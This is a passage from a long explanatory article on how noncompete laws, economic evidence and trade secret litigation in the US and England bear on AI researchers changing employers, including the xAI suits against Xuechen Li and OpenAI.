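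Massachusetts debated noncompetes for about a decade before passing a law in 2018. Legislators considered a complete ban modelled on California's, but compromised by banning noncompetes for lower-level workers and generally capping the rest at one year. The court thought this policy deserved as much respect as California's. It also noted that Hermalyn had never worked for DraftKings from California, but had travelled to Massachusetts for work at least 25 times. California's 2024 laws didn't help him, partly because their drafters had conceded that the laws could not bind courts elsewhere.

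The Boston researcher would probably lose in Massachusetts for the same reasons. She would have a much better case if she had worked for the Boston company from San Francisco all along. In 2018, Massachusetts's highest court applied California law to a man who had signed his contract, worked, and then joined a competitor, all in California. Section 925 might also protect her if she had worked from San Francisco.

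She could ask the Massachusetts court to let her work in California while barring her from competing in the rest of the country. Hermalyn asked for this, and the First Circuit refused. Online sports betting is illegal in California, so he would have been working from Los Angeles with customers in other states. An AI company does have customers in California, but a model trained in San Francisco competes with the Boston company's models everywhere, so a judge could easily reach the same result. The order against Hermalyn covered only the United States, because the trial judge had refused to make it worldwide.

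The researcher would probably win in California. In early 2026, a federal court there voided the covenants of a former chief executive of Envista, a dental products company, even though his contract specified Delaware law (Bloomberg Law, *Case*, 2026). In August 2026, a state appeal court refused to enforce a franchise noncompete with a New Jersey clause (Lathrop GPM, *California Court of Appeal Holds Post-Term Noncompete Unenforceable Under California Law*). That case concerned franchisees rather than employees, but it raised the same kind of conflict between a contract and California policy.

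But she could not count on a California judge to stop the Massachusetts case. The California Supreme Court's *Advanced Bionics v. Medtronic* (2002) concerned Mark Stultz, who managed products at the medical device company Medtronic in Minnesota and had a two-year noncompete. In June 2000 he resigned, joined Advanced Bionics in California, and sued Medtronic there the same day. Medtronic sued in Minnesota two days later. Within weeks each court had issued orders to protect its own case from the other, and Medtronic told the Minnesota judge that it couldn't attend a hearing because the California judge had forbidden it.

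The California Supreme Court lifted the order against Medtronic. It agreed that California had a strong interest in protecting workers from noncompetes, but held that only exceptional circumstances would justify stopping a case in another state. It accepted that the two courts might reach conflicting judgments. The California Court of Appeal followed this decision in *Biosense Webster, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2006) and lifted an order that kept an employer from suing three former employees outside California.

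Medtronic's lawyers later secured dismissal of the California suit, according to Robins Kaplan's *Advanced Bionics v. Medtronic, Inc*. The judges had decided only that the California court should not have stopped Medtronic from suing elsewhere, and they assumed that a California court might well find Stultz's clause void. The firm therefore overstates the ruling when it says the case established that noncompetes are enforceable in California.

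Filing first can still help, especially if both cases are in federal court. In 2025 four insurance workers in Oregon left Marsh & McLennan for a competitor, and one of them sued before the company did. A New York judge then paused Marsh's case so that the Oregon court could decide where the dispute belonged, as Foley & Lardner's *51 Imperfect Solutions to Noncompete Law* recounted. The Oregon judge sent the worker's case to New York within weeks because the workers' contracts specified New York. In December the New York court applied New York law and barred the workers from taking more of Marsh's clients.

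Under section 16600.5, an old employer that sues also risks losing a countersuit. In *NetRoadshow, Inc. v. Lisa Carrandi* (2025), a company sued a former employee under a contract governed by Georgia law, and she countersued under the California statute. The trial judge dismissed her claim because of the Georgia clause. The Eleventh Circuit revived it because the clause covered only rights under the contract and her claim came from a statute. It left the trial court to decide whether California law applied and whether the state could constitutionally extend it that far. Carrandi had moved to California while still working for NetRoadshow, according to Foley & Lardner's *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Open the Door to Potential Extraterritorial Application*, so her connection to the state was stronger than Hermalyn's.

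Seyfarth's *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026) reported that a North Carolina court went further in June 2026. The biotechnology company BioSkryb had sued Jason West, a co-founder who had started another company, partly to enforce his promise not to solicit its customers and staff. BioSkryb dropped its claims, but West pursued his own under section 16600.5, and the court held BioSkryb liable for trying to enforce a void restriction. West's contract specified California law, which limits the threat to employers elsewhere. The Boston company specified Massachusetts law in its contract, and could protect itself further by extending that choice to every claim arising from her employment.

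A researcher who had signed her noncompete in London would face a similar conflict between courts. A California judge would probably not stop Google from seeking an injunction in England, since *Advanced Bionics* relied partly on cases about suits in other countries. But California doesn't have to enforce an English injunction. The US Constitution requires states to respect each other's final judgments, not those of foreign countries, and California's main statute on foreign judgments covers awards of money, not injunctions. Section 16600.5 might also let her sue Google in its home state for trying to enforce the clause. That claim would at least fit the law's stated purpose of helping California employers hire people to work in the state.

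### The federal rule

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, issued a rule that would have banned new noncompetes and cancelled most existing ones, with an exception for the sale of a business. The FTC estimated that about 30 million workers, one in five, had a noncompete.

The rule would have left existing noncompetes in force only for senior executives, who still could not have signed new ones. An executive had to earn at least $151,164 a year and hold a policy-making position, meaning one with the authority to make final decisions about significant aspects of the business. A researcher who led a training team would easily have met the pay requirement but would probably have lacked that authority, leaving her free to join a competitor despite any noncompete she had signed.

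The FTC relied on two sections of a 1914 statute for its power to make the rule. Section 5 prohibits unfair methods of competition, and section 6(g) allows the agency to make rules to carry out the statute. The FTC reasoned that it could declare noncompetes an unfair method of competition under section 5 and use section 6(g) to ban them.

Ryan, a tax services firm in Dallas, sued, and Judge Ada Brown set the rule aside on 20 August 2024, two weeks before it was due to take effect. She decided that section 6(g) let the FTC make rules about its own procedures but not rules that bind businesses on competition, partly because Congress had set no penalty for breaking a rule made under it. She also found the ban arbitrary because no state had enacted one so broad, so studies of state laws could not show its effects, and because the FTC had not properly explained why it rejected narrower options.

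The FTC had a serious argument that it could issue the ban. In 1973 a federal appeal court in Washington upheld an FTC rule requiring petrol stations to post octane ratings, and read section 6(g) as a power to make binding rules. Two years later Congress created a separate procedure for consumer protection rules but left unchanged whatever power the FTC had to make competition rules. Rohit Chopra and Lina Khan argued in a 2020 law review article that competition rules would give businesses clearer notice than slow, expensive lawsuits. Khan chaired the FTC when it adopted the ban. A month before Brown's decision, a federal judge in Pennsylvania found that the agency probably did have the power to make such rules.

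Section 6(g) is worded broadly enough to support Khan's position. But the Supreme Court has recently required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a rule of great economic importance, and one short clause in a 1914 law would have been a weak basis for cancelling millions of contracts.

No appeals court decided the question. The FTC had appealed, but its leadership changed after the 2024 election, and on 5 September 2025 it voted 3-1 to drop its appeals and accept the end of the rule. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the rule would have displaced hundreds of laws in 46 states and was obviously illegal. He agreed that noncompetes can be "pernicious" but preferred to challenge them one employer at a time. He noted that the previous leadership had brought only four noncompete cases in four years.

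### What still applies to highly paid researchers

The day before the vote, the FTC had accused Gateway, the largest pet cremation company in the United States, of making nearly all new staff, including hourly workers who ran the crematories, sign one-year noncompetes. It proposed an order to stop this. According to Gibson Dunn's *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* (2025), the order exempted very senior managers and people with unique access to confidential information. If the FTC used the same terms in AI, most researchers working on a laboratory's best models would fall into the second group.

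Mark Meador, another commissioner who voted to drop the appeals, listed the factors he would consider in future cases. Several favour an AI company, including the skill and pay of its workers and the risk that a competitor would take advantage of the company's investment. The company's market power and the availability of less restrictive protections, such as confidentiality agreements, could count against it. An AI laboratory that imposed noncompetes on its cooks and receptionists would be a more likely target than one that imposed them only on its researchers.

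State law therefore matters most. In September 2025 Gibson Dunn, which had represented Ryan, counted four states that banned nearly all noncompetes: California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma. These bans apply regardless of a researcher's pay. Minnesota's, the newest, covers contracts signed since July 2023. Minnesota courts restricted Stultz's work for Advanced Bionics in 2000 under a clause that would be unenforceable if a Minnesotan signed it today.

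Dozens of other states restrict noncompetes by income or profession. Illinois, for example, bars them for people who earn $75,000 a year or less, which doesn't help AI researchers. Massachusetts protects researchers slightly more by capping noncompetes at one year and regulating how employers present them. Employers can't always avoid these laws by writing a more favorable state's law into the contract. Delaware judges have recently refused to apply Delaware law to some workers whose contracts specified it, according to Foley & Lardner, and in one case they voided a noncompete under the law of Alabama, where the employee lived and worked.

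Florida has gone in the opposite direction from California. Since July 2025, its CHOICE Act has presumed that a noncompete of up to four years is enforceable if the worker earns more than twice the county's average wage and the employer has given the required notice. If the worker breaks the agreement, judges must grant an injunction. The Act therefore strengthens noncompetes for the well-paid specialists AI companies want to keep. If one of them left a Miami company for a competitor in San Francisco, a Florida judge would probably order her to stop working there, but a California judge would probably find the noncompete void.

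Congress could settle such conflicts, but the latest bill would not resolve them. On 22 October 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, introduced H.R. 10879 with the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna. The bill would ban existing and future noncompetes for workers who earn less than a set amount, reportedly $100,000 a year, according to EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026). As of 24 October, it was in a House committee with no hearing scheduled. Almost everyone who trains large AI models earns too much to benefit from the ban.

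## What noncompetes do to movement, pay and research

Economists have two rival accounts of what a noncompete does. The first is that it protects investment. A laboratory that pays for a year of failed experiments, or trains a new graduate to run very large models, benefits less if the researcher can take what she learned to a competitor. If a noncompete prevents that, the laboratory will spend more on research and training, and it may have to pay her extra to sign. The second is that a noncompete suppresses competition. Rivals stop bidding for the researcher, so her employer can pay her less, and ideas that would have spread as people changed jobs stay inside the laboratory.

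Both accounts predict that people will change jobs less often, so evidence of less movement doesn't show which is right. Pay and the amount of new research are better tests. Comparing people who signed noncompetes with people who didn't isn't enough, because the companies with the most to protect are the most likely to use them. Economists have therefore looked for changes in the law that companies did not expect and, more recently, for ways to assign noncompetes at random.

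### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The argument about technology workers began with a comparison of Silicon Valley and Route 128, the highway around Boston where many computer companies had their offices. AnnaLee Saxenian's 1994 book *Regional Advantage* credited Silicon Valley's lead partly to a culture in which engineers moved easily between companies. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this culture had a legal cause, since California refused to enforce noncompetes while Massachusetts enforced them.

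Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested the idea in 2006 with monthly survey data from 20 metropolitan areas. They found that computer workers changed employers more often in California, but that Californians in other industries did so no more often than other Americans, even though the state's ban on noncompetes covers every industry. They warned that they had no direct evidence that the law was responsible and could not rule out local culture as the cause.

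In an interview for *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas* (Smith, 2026), Stanford economist Kate Reinmuth explained why comparing California with Massachusetts doesn't isolate the effect of noncompetes. The states differ legally, economically and politically in many ways, and innovative companies may choose a state because of its law on noncompetes. Researchers also can't compare the periods before and after California adopted its rule, because it dates from 1872, long before either state had a computer industry.

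### Michigan's accident

Michigan accidentally created a better test in March 1985, when its legislature revised the state's competition law and repealed a 1905 ban on noncompetes along with several other statutes. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention noncompetes. Louis Rabaut, a Michigan lawyer, told Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, "We were not even thinking about noncompete language." Noncompetes that workers had already signed, which had been void, immediately became enforceable.

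The three researchers used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had been active before the repeal. Each patent names the inventor and usually the employer, so consecutive patents with different employers indicate a move. The researchers compared the change in Michigan with that in ten states that still voided noncompetes. In a 2008 draft of their 2009 paper, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The drop was larger for inventors who worked in a narrow technical field or whose inventions built mainly on their own employer's patents.

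For some years after 1985, Michigan inventors changed jobs about as often as before, while inventors elsewhere moved more and more, so mobility in Michigan fell only relative to other states. California was one of the comparison states, so some of the gap could reflect the growth of Silicon Valley rather than a change in Michigan, although the researchers adjusted for industry and year. Patent records also miss any job that an inventor took and left without patenting.

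Some inventors left Michigan altogether. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) measured the share of patents that recorded an inventor's move to a state that voids noncompetes. After the repeal, this share rose from 0.24% to 0.32% in Michigan and fell from 0.20% to 0.13% in the comparison states. Moves from Michigan to states that enforce noncompetes went down, which suggests that a weak economy was not the only reason people left. The result held even without the inventors who moved to California.

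The evidence is mixed for their conclusion that Michigan lost its best people in particular. Among inventors whose patents drew many citations, Michigan's rate hardly changed (0.27% to 0.31%), and most of the difference came from a sharp fall in the other states. Among inventors with many collaborators, Michigan's own rate more than doubled, from 0.21% to 0.51%. These percentages come from a sample of 23,351 patents, which implies only about 50 moves in total, so a few unusual careers could shift them.

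### Pay

Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) estimates that the ban raised these workers' mobility by about 11% and new hires' pay by about 4%. Hawaii's technology industry is small and far from any other, so it is a poor guide to London or San Francisco. But *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) lists several other studies of state law that also found that pay and mobility rose when noncompetes became harder to enforce.

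Michigan fits this pattern. After 1985 its technical workers became more likely to switch industries, and those who switched earned less, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016). They apparently avoided their old employers' competitors by taking jobs where their skills were worth less.

*The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) traced the loss of pay to weaker outside options. Many workers get a raise by showing their employer a better offer, but this is less effective when both sides know that a court could stop the worker from accepting it. When employers are short of staff, pay therefore rises less than it would without enforceable noncompetes.

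Highly educated workers may be an exception. Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn (2026), in *The Impact of Noncompetes on Wages and Job Tenure*, followed Americans through their careers and found that in the four years after workers signed a noncompete, wages grew more slowly for the less educated and faster for the highly educated. The investment account predicts this result if employers train and promote the people they can keep. Alternatively, ambitious professionals may tend to sign noncompetes when they move into jobs with better prospects, in which case their pay would have risen anyway.

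### Patents and the spread of ideas

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, asked which account is right about research. They scored each state's law from 0 to 1 by how easily an employer could enforce a noncompete. They found 26 usable changes between 1991 and 2016, of which 17 made enforcement easier and nine made it harder. Judges made most of these changes in rulings that companies could not easily have foreseen.

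In one of the rulings, in 2004, Ohio's Supreme Court decided that letting existing staff keep their jobs was enough to offer in return for signing a noncompete. Employers previously had to give them something more, such as a raise. After the ruling, patenting in Ohio fell compared with a weighted average of states whose law had not changed. Among inventors of business software, moves between Ohio companies dropped sharply below moves into and out of the state. A general slump would probably have reduced all three kinds of move, whereas a noncompete mostly blocks moves to nearby competitors.

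Across all 26 changes, an average step towards stricter enforcement (0.09 on the scale) cut a state's corporate patents by about 13% after five years. Smith reports a fall of about 14% for the version published in 2026, with larger falls among the most novel patents and among venture-backed companies. The share of inventors who changed employers fell by 22%, from about one in 200.

Reinmuth and Rockall found that patents on manufacturing processes didn't fall more than patents on products. They should have if companies had kept inventing but patented less because noncompetes made secrecy safer, since a process is easier to hide than a product that competitors can buy and take apart. Reinmuth and Rockall also found that companies with earlier patents patented less, so a shortage of new companies can't explain the whole fall. They think the main reason is that inventors carried fewer ideas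 from one company to another.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, also found that stricter enforcement reduced patents, but their work gives the investment account some support. Companies spent more on research when they could hold their staff. Invention still fell overall because the benefit of the extra spending was smaller than the loss from ideas that no longer spread.

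Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes led to fewer new businesses, while Reinmuth and Rockall found no clear effect. Reinmuth and Rockall counted applications to register businesses of nearly every kind, so a fall in technology startups could have been too small to notice in the total.

Reinmuth and Rockall's findings also conflict with the Michigan research, because they found no significant rise in the number of inventors who left a state after it tightened its law. The size of the changes may explain this, since Michigan went from a complete ban to ordinary enforcement, whereas most of the 26 changes they studied were modest. For the same reason, their estimate is an unreliable guide to the effect of a complete ban. They assume that each step along the scale has the same proportional effect, so a step of 0.21 would cut patents by 28%, but they acknowledge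 that large changes might not work that way.

### An experiment with 14,000 job offers

All these studies examine what the law allows rather than which workers signed noncompetes. Cowgill and colleagues got around this by persuading two American investment firms to let them assign noncompetes at random. In 2023 the first firm offered work to 13,851 freelance recruiters from a pool of about 29,000. The job was to read eight résumés and pick promising candidates, for one hour's pay at either $25 or $60.

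A third of the contracts had no noncompete. Another third had the clause on page seven, where the firm had previously put it. The rest had it on page one and required a separate signature for it. The clause barred work for competitors anywhere in the United States for six months. Every contract contained a confidentiality agreement. The firm had promised the researchers that it would never enforce either restriction, but the recruiters did not know this.

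Few recruiters noticed a noncompete on page seven of their contract. Half of those who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page, and recruiters given this version were about as likely to do the job as those with no noncompete. When the clause was on page one, 15% fewer recruiters completed the task, and the firm would have had to pay about $12 more an hour to win them back. Higher pay did not make recruiters especially willing to accept a noncompete, so those who signed one earned no more than those who didn't.

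About four weeks later the second firm, a competitor, offered the same people similar work. At first the noncompetes made no detectable difference. Then the first firm sent everyone a routine reminder of their obligations. After the reminder, 39% of the recruiters who hadn't signed a noncompete had a contract with the competitor. Signing the prominent clause lowered this share by about 12 percentage points, and signing the hidden one by about 20. Cowgill and colleagues suspect that people who knowingly signed a noncompete had already decided that nobody would enforce it.

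Recruiters could also leak secrets in the second job by completing it with the first firm's confidential résumés, which the researchers had altered slightly so that they could recognise them. Only 4% of recruiters shared one, far fewer than a panel of forecasters had expected, and recruiters without a noncompete did so no more often than those bound by one. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that noncompetes reduced movement and earnings without protecting secrets any better than a confidentiality agreement alone.

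That conclusion is sound for résumés, but there are three reasons not to extend it to other secrets. First, every contract contained a confidentiality agreement, so nobody can tell whether recruiters would have leaked as little without one. Second, only about 1% of recruiters without a noncompete leaked after the reminder, so a noncompete could prevent very little. Third, a résumé is a document that a recruiter can easily decide not to forward, unlike the tacit knowledge that an engineer takes to a new job. Cowgill and colleagues accept that their result may not hold for other kinds of secret.

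In his review *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses* (2026), Evan Starr reads recent research as showing that noncompetes, and laws that enforce them, reduce movement, pay, innovation and the founding of companies, and that milder contract terms seem to protect employers well enough in many cases. Starr co-wrote several of the studies in this field, but economists who did not work on them have reached similar results on movement and patents. The evidence on movement is the strongest, and the evidence on secrets is much thinner because it rests heavily on one experiment. Starr also doubts that leaving the law to each state works well, partly because noncompetes affect workers in neighbouring states and partly because people obey clauses that no court would enforce.

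### Why people obey void clauses

Cowgill and colleagues model how a worker weighs a possible noncompete when she considers a contract. Its expected cost to her is *n* × *e* × *k*, where *n* is her estimate of the chance that the contract contains one, *e* is her estimate of the chance that it would actually stop her, and *k* is what she would lose if it did. If she puts *n* at 10% and *e* at 30%, and a blocked job would cost her $10,000, the expected cost is $300, which may be too little to justify reading the contract closely. When she later resigns and her employer reminds her of the clause, *n* rises to 100% and the expected cost to $3,000.

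A California court would almost never enforce the clause, but *e* depends on what she believes, and J.J. Prescott and Starr found in 2024 that workers there generally don't know that noncompetes are void. Employers have had little reason to tell them. Marx and colleagues cite research showing that 58% of the California companies in a database of executive contracts from 1992 to 2004 used noncompetes. In early 2024, California tried to correct workers' misunderstanding by making employers send notices.

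In the recruiter experiment, noncompetes deterred people about equally whether or not their home state enforced them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the contracts specified Florida law, and a recruiter in California might reasonably have worried about being sued in Florida.

Even a worker who knows she would win may not want the cost and delay of a lawsuit. In most cases nobody sues. Matt Marx studied people who had left their industry when they changed jobs, and found only one who had done so because of a legal threat. Marx and colleagues also met a search engineer in New York who had accepted a job at a nearby competitor. His old employer threatened him but never sued, and the competitor moved the job to its California office. He told them the noncompete "is the only reason I'm working in California today".

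### How much of this applies to AI researchers

Nobody has studied noncompetes among the few thousand people who build the most capable AI models. These people differ from freelance recruiters in almost every way that mattered in the experiment. The DeepMind staff who asked Nando de Freitas how to escape their noncompetes plainly knew about them, and a researcher choosing between three laboratories will probably have a lawyer read the contract. A void clause should therefore deter her much less than it deters most people. In San Francisco, her new employer's lawyers will tell her that she can ignore it.

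Noncompetes may be valid in London, so the Michigan inventors are a better guide to their effects there. Enforcement in Michigan reduced movement between employers most among specialists. Researchers who train very large models are specialists too, and nearly every employer that wants to hire them competes with their current one. A software developer with broader skills could avoid the restriction by taking a job at a bank.

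The Michigan research also suggests that some London researchers would leave for California, as the New York engineer did. Unlike Michigan's inventors, they would have to emigrate and get a visa, but they would also have more to gain. A competitor can offer to pay a researcher while she waits out her noncompete, or hold a job open for a year, whereas a recruiter with an hour's work on offer had nobody to do that for him.

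The findings on pay are harder to apply to AI researchers. AI companies compete so hard for researchers that one may get a large raise even if she has signed a noncompete, and the faster wage growth of highly educated signers is consistent with this. But a noncompete still weakens her bargaining position if her employer knows she can't start at a competitor for a year, so she could be very well paid and still earn less than she would without it.

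Reinmuth and Rockall estimate larger effects for novel patents and venture-backed companies, which suggests that noncompetes would slow AI research more than most other research. That is a reasonable guess, but AI laboratories keep many of their training methods secret instead of patenting them, and ideas also spread through published papers and models that anyone can download.

Their estimates also describe whole states, not a single company deciding whether to use noncompetes. If every laboratory in London binds its staff, each laboratory loses the chance to hire people with experience elsewhere. Rabaut said that Michigan employers liked the noncompete as a "hiring shield" but came to see that they had lost their "hiring sword". A laboratory that binds its own staff while its competitors don't can protect itself from losing people and still hire from those competitors, though some candidates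 will refuse to join, as some recruiters did when the clause was on page one.

DeepMind's recent losses don't show how much noncompetes limit movement. Zeki's figures count people who left, whatever they had signed. Nobody knows how many others stayed because of a noncompete, or turned down a job at DeepMind to avoid one. Someone who waits out a twelve-month noncompete and then joins Anthropic also counts as a loss, even though the clause delayed the move for as long as it legally could.

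Comparing DeepMind's London staff with Google's in California would have the same flaw as comparing Silicon Valley with Route 128, because the two groups differ in much more than the law. The reform that Andy Burnham has promised could allow a better comparison. If Parliament frees researchers to join startups but not large competitors, economists could check whether moves from DeepMind to startups rise faster than moves to OpenAI. The numbers would be small, as in Michigan, so economists would probably need several years of data to tell an effect of the law from chance.

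## Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

California voids noncompetes, but a laboratory there can still sue a researcher who takes its trade secrets to a competitor. According to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies are turning to these suits partly because other kinds of intellectual property do little to protect their technology. A suit is a serious threat to someone who copied files before leaving, but a much weaker one to someone who only remembers what she learned.

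### What an employer must prove

Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016 so that companies could bring trade secret claims in federal court. State trade secret laws still apply. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that an employer must show that it has a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means.

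A trade secret must be hard for competitors to find out, but it need not be written down, since the Act covers information "whether tangible or intangible". It can also be a negative result. The commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of costly research proving that a process does not work.

Reasonable measures are the ordinary precautions a careful company takes. When Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, it said it had let only a small group see the code for its Grok models, watched for unusual downloads, and made departing staff certify that they had returned or deleted everything confidential.

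Improper means include theft and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not independent invention or reverse engineering a purchased product. A confidentiality agreement helps an employer by creating a clear duty of secrecy. A former employee who then passes on a secret breaches the agreement and may also violate the Act.

An employer that wins can recover its losses and the defendant's gains, and a judge may add up to twice that sum if the theft was wilful and malicious. A judge can also issue an injunction to prevent misappropriation before it happens, but the order may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions the judge places on the new job must rest on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on work, such as California's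 section 16600. A judge could therefore keep a researcher off a project for some months if she had copied its plans, but not simply because she had read them.

### Secrets and skill in England

English judges rely mainly on *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986) to distinguish trade secrets from general skill. Fowler managed sales for Faccenda, which sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He left, set up a competing van business and hired several of his old colleagues. None of them had signed a noncompete. Faccenda sued them for using what they knew about its customers, routes, delivery times and prices, and lost.

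The Court of Appeal held that an employee owes a wide duty of loyalty while employed, so she may not copy or deliberately memorise a customer list to use later. Once she leaves, an unwritten duty protects only trade secrets, such as a secret manufacturing process, and information that is just as confidential. Other information she happens to remember becomes part of her own skill, even if her employer called it confidential. To decide whether the duty still protects a piece of information, a judge considers the kind of job, the kind of information, whether the employer stressed its secrecy, and whether anyone could separate it from the rest of what she knows. A written confidentiality agreement may protect more than the unwritten duty, but judges have disagreed about how much more.

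### The argument for inevitable disclosure

An employer's argument from inevitable disclosure has five premises.

1. The departing employee knows her old employer's trade secrets.
2. Her new job will require decisions to which those secrets are relevant.
3. However honest she is, she cannot make those decisions as if she did not know them.
4. Relying on the secrets would be misappropriation, which a court may prevent before it happens.
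5. Only a ban on taking the job would prevent it.

A federal appeals court in Chicago accepted this argument in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its plans for the coming year, including how it would price and promote its sports drinks and teas. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with PepsiCo but no noncompete. Quaker Oats hired him to help run Gatorade and Snapple. The court compared PepsiCo to a team whose player had joined its opponent "playbook in hand" just before a big game, and upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months. Redmond hurt his case by misleading PepsiCo about whether he had accepted Quaker's offer, which made his promise to keep its secrets harder to trust.

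Douglas Whyte was in a similar position when he left the lock manufacturer Schlage for its competitor Kwikset. He had handled Schlage's sales to Home Depot, which both companies supplied, and had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the California Court of Appeal refused to bar him from the new job. The court required evidence that he had misused trade secrets or was about to, and his knowledge and similar new role were not enough. It also objected that a ban would give Schlage a noncompete that Whyte had never agreed to and that would have been unenforceable in California even if he had.

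The objection to the outcome is the stronger of the two. The third premise is often true, and a person's honesty does not refute it. But a worker who turned down a noncompete, or accepted lower pay to avoid one, should be able to rely on its absence. The 2016 Act comes close to California's position, but it does not protect everyone, because an employer in Illinois can add a state-law claim to its federal one and ask for the kind of order PepsiCo got.

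### A researcher who took no files

Suppose a researcher in Chicago resigns after her team has tried twenty training methods, eighteen of which failed. She takes nothing with her and has no noncompete.

The first premise probably holds, because the record of failures was expensive to produce and would save a competitor money. In most states, it is no defence that she only remembers the record. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court held a pension analyst liable for using his old firm's client list, though he had only memorized it. But some of the eighteen failures may not be secret, because other laboratories will have tried the obvious methods too. She can't tell from inside one company which failures those are.

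The second premise is easy to establish if her new employer also trains large models. The third is more convincing for her than it was for Redmond, who could have tried to set prices from market data alone. To avoid using what she knows, she would have to recommend, or silently tolerate, a method she expects to fail. The fourth premise requires that her silence or her warning be a misappropriation, which depends on how specific her knowledge is. "Method twelve becomes unstable at this learning rate after three weeks" looks like a secret, while "I don't trust results from small tests of that kind" looks like the skill that a worker is free to use under *Faccenda*.

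An employer will struggle most to support the fifth premise. A large company that hires the researcher could assign her to different work for six months, and her old employer would need to explain why that was not enough. A startup with only one training team would have no other work to give her.

A judge in Illinois might bar her from the job for a few months, although *PepsiCo* would be easier to distinguish if she had been candid about where she was going. She could start at once in San Francisco, and probably in London too. In *Caterpillar Logistics v Huesca de Crean* (2012), the Court of Appeal refused to bar a former manager from a new job because of a confidentiality agreement. English courts accept much of the reasoning behind inevitable disclosure, but they use it to justify a noncompete that the worker has signed, as they did in the case of Dyson's engineer Pellerey.

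If a researcher starts work at a new company, her old employer can sue only over something she does after that. In *Al Minor*, the employer could prove its claim because the clients knew who had called them. It is harder to prove that a researcher talked a colleague out of a doomed experiment, because the experiment is never run.

### The cases so far

The best-known trade secret case about AI concerned self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, downloaded about 14,000 files before he resigned in January 2016. He founded a company that Uber bought later that year. Google's project, by then called Waymo, sued Uber in 2017 after a supplier accidentally sent Waymo a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. Uber fired Levandowski and settled during the trial in February 2018, for shares worth about $245 million. He later pleaded guilty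 to stealing one of the files and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served it.

Linwei Ding, another Google engineer, tried harder to hide his copying. He pasted text from internal files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. While still at Google, he took a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government.

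xAI's case against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, also concerns copies. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, the company accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, computer misuse and fraud. He had accepted a job at OpenAI. By xAI's account, he uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, sold about $7 million of shares and resigned three days later. The company also alleged that he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he has since invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

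On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. The order seems at odds with the Act's ban on orders that keep a person from a job, but it was temporary and depended on the files he allegedly held, so he could have ended it by deleting them. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that his lawyer had also conceded that the judge would issue some order. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

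xAI then sued OpenAI itself. Eight xAI staff had left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI alleged that a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had also copied code. OpenAI answered that he deleted it before he started. Its lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI was relying on inevitable disclosure under another name. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", in words that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quoted. She let xAI try again.

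The second version of the suit raised a problem close to that of the researcher who remembers failures. OpenAI had asked Li to give a presentation about a past project in his interviews. xAI said that his slides covered the sources of problems in training, its experience with different recipes, and which methods worked best. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed this version too, and did not allow xAI to amend it again. She explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* that asking a candidate about past work is routine in hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The first slide was marked "confidential", but xAI had not alleged that Li showed the slides, and OpenAI's engineers could have taken the word to refer to his own agreement with OpenAI to keep the interviews secret.

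Lin added that even if OpenAI had known it was hearing secrets, that alone would not have made it liable. Under the Act, a company "acquires" a secret only by doing something to get it, and xAI had not alleged that OpenAI did so or that it used what Li said. This rule keeps employers from being liable whenever a candidate reveals a secret. It also lets a laboratory learn a good deal from interviewing its competitors' staff at little legal risk, as long as it doesn't ask for secrets or visibly use them.

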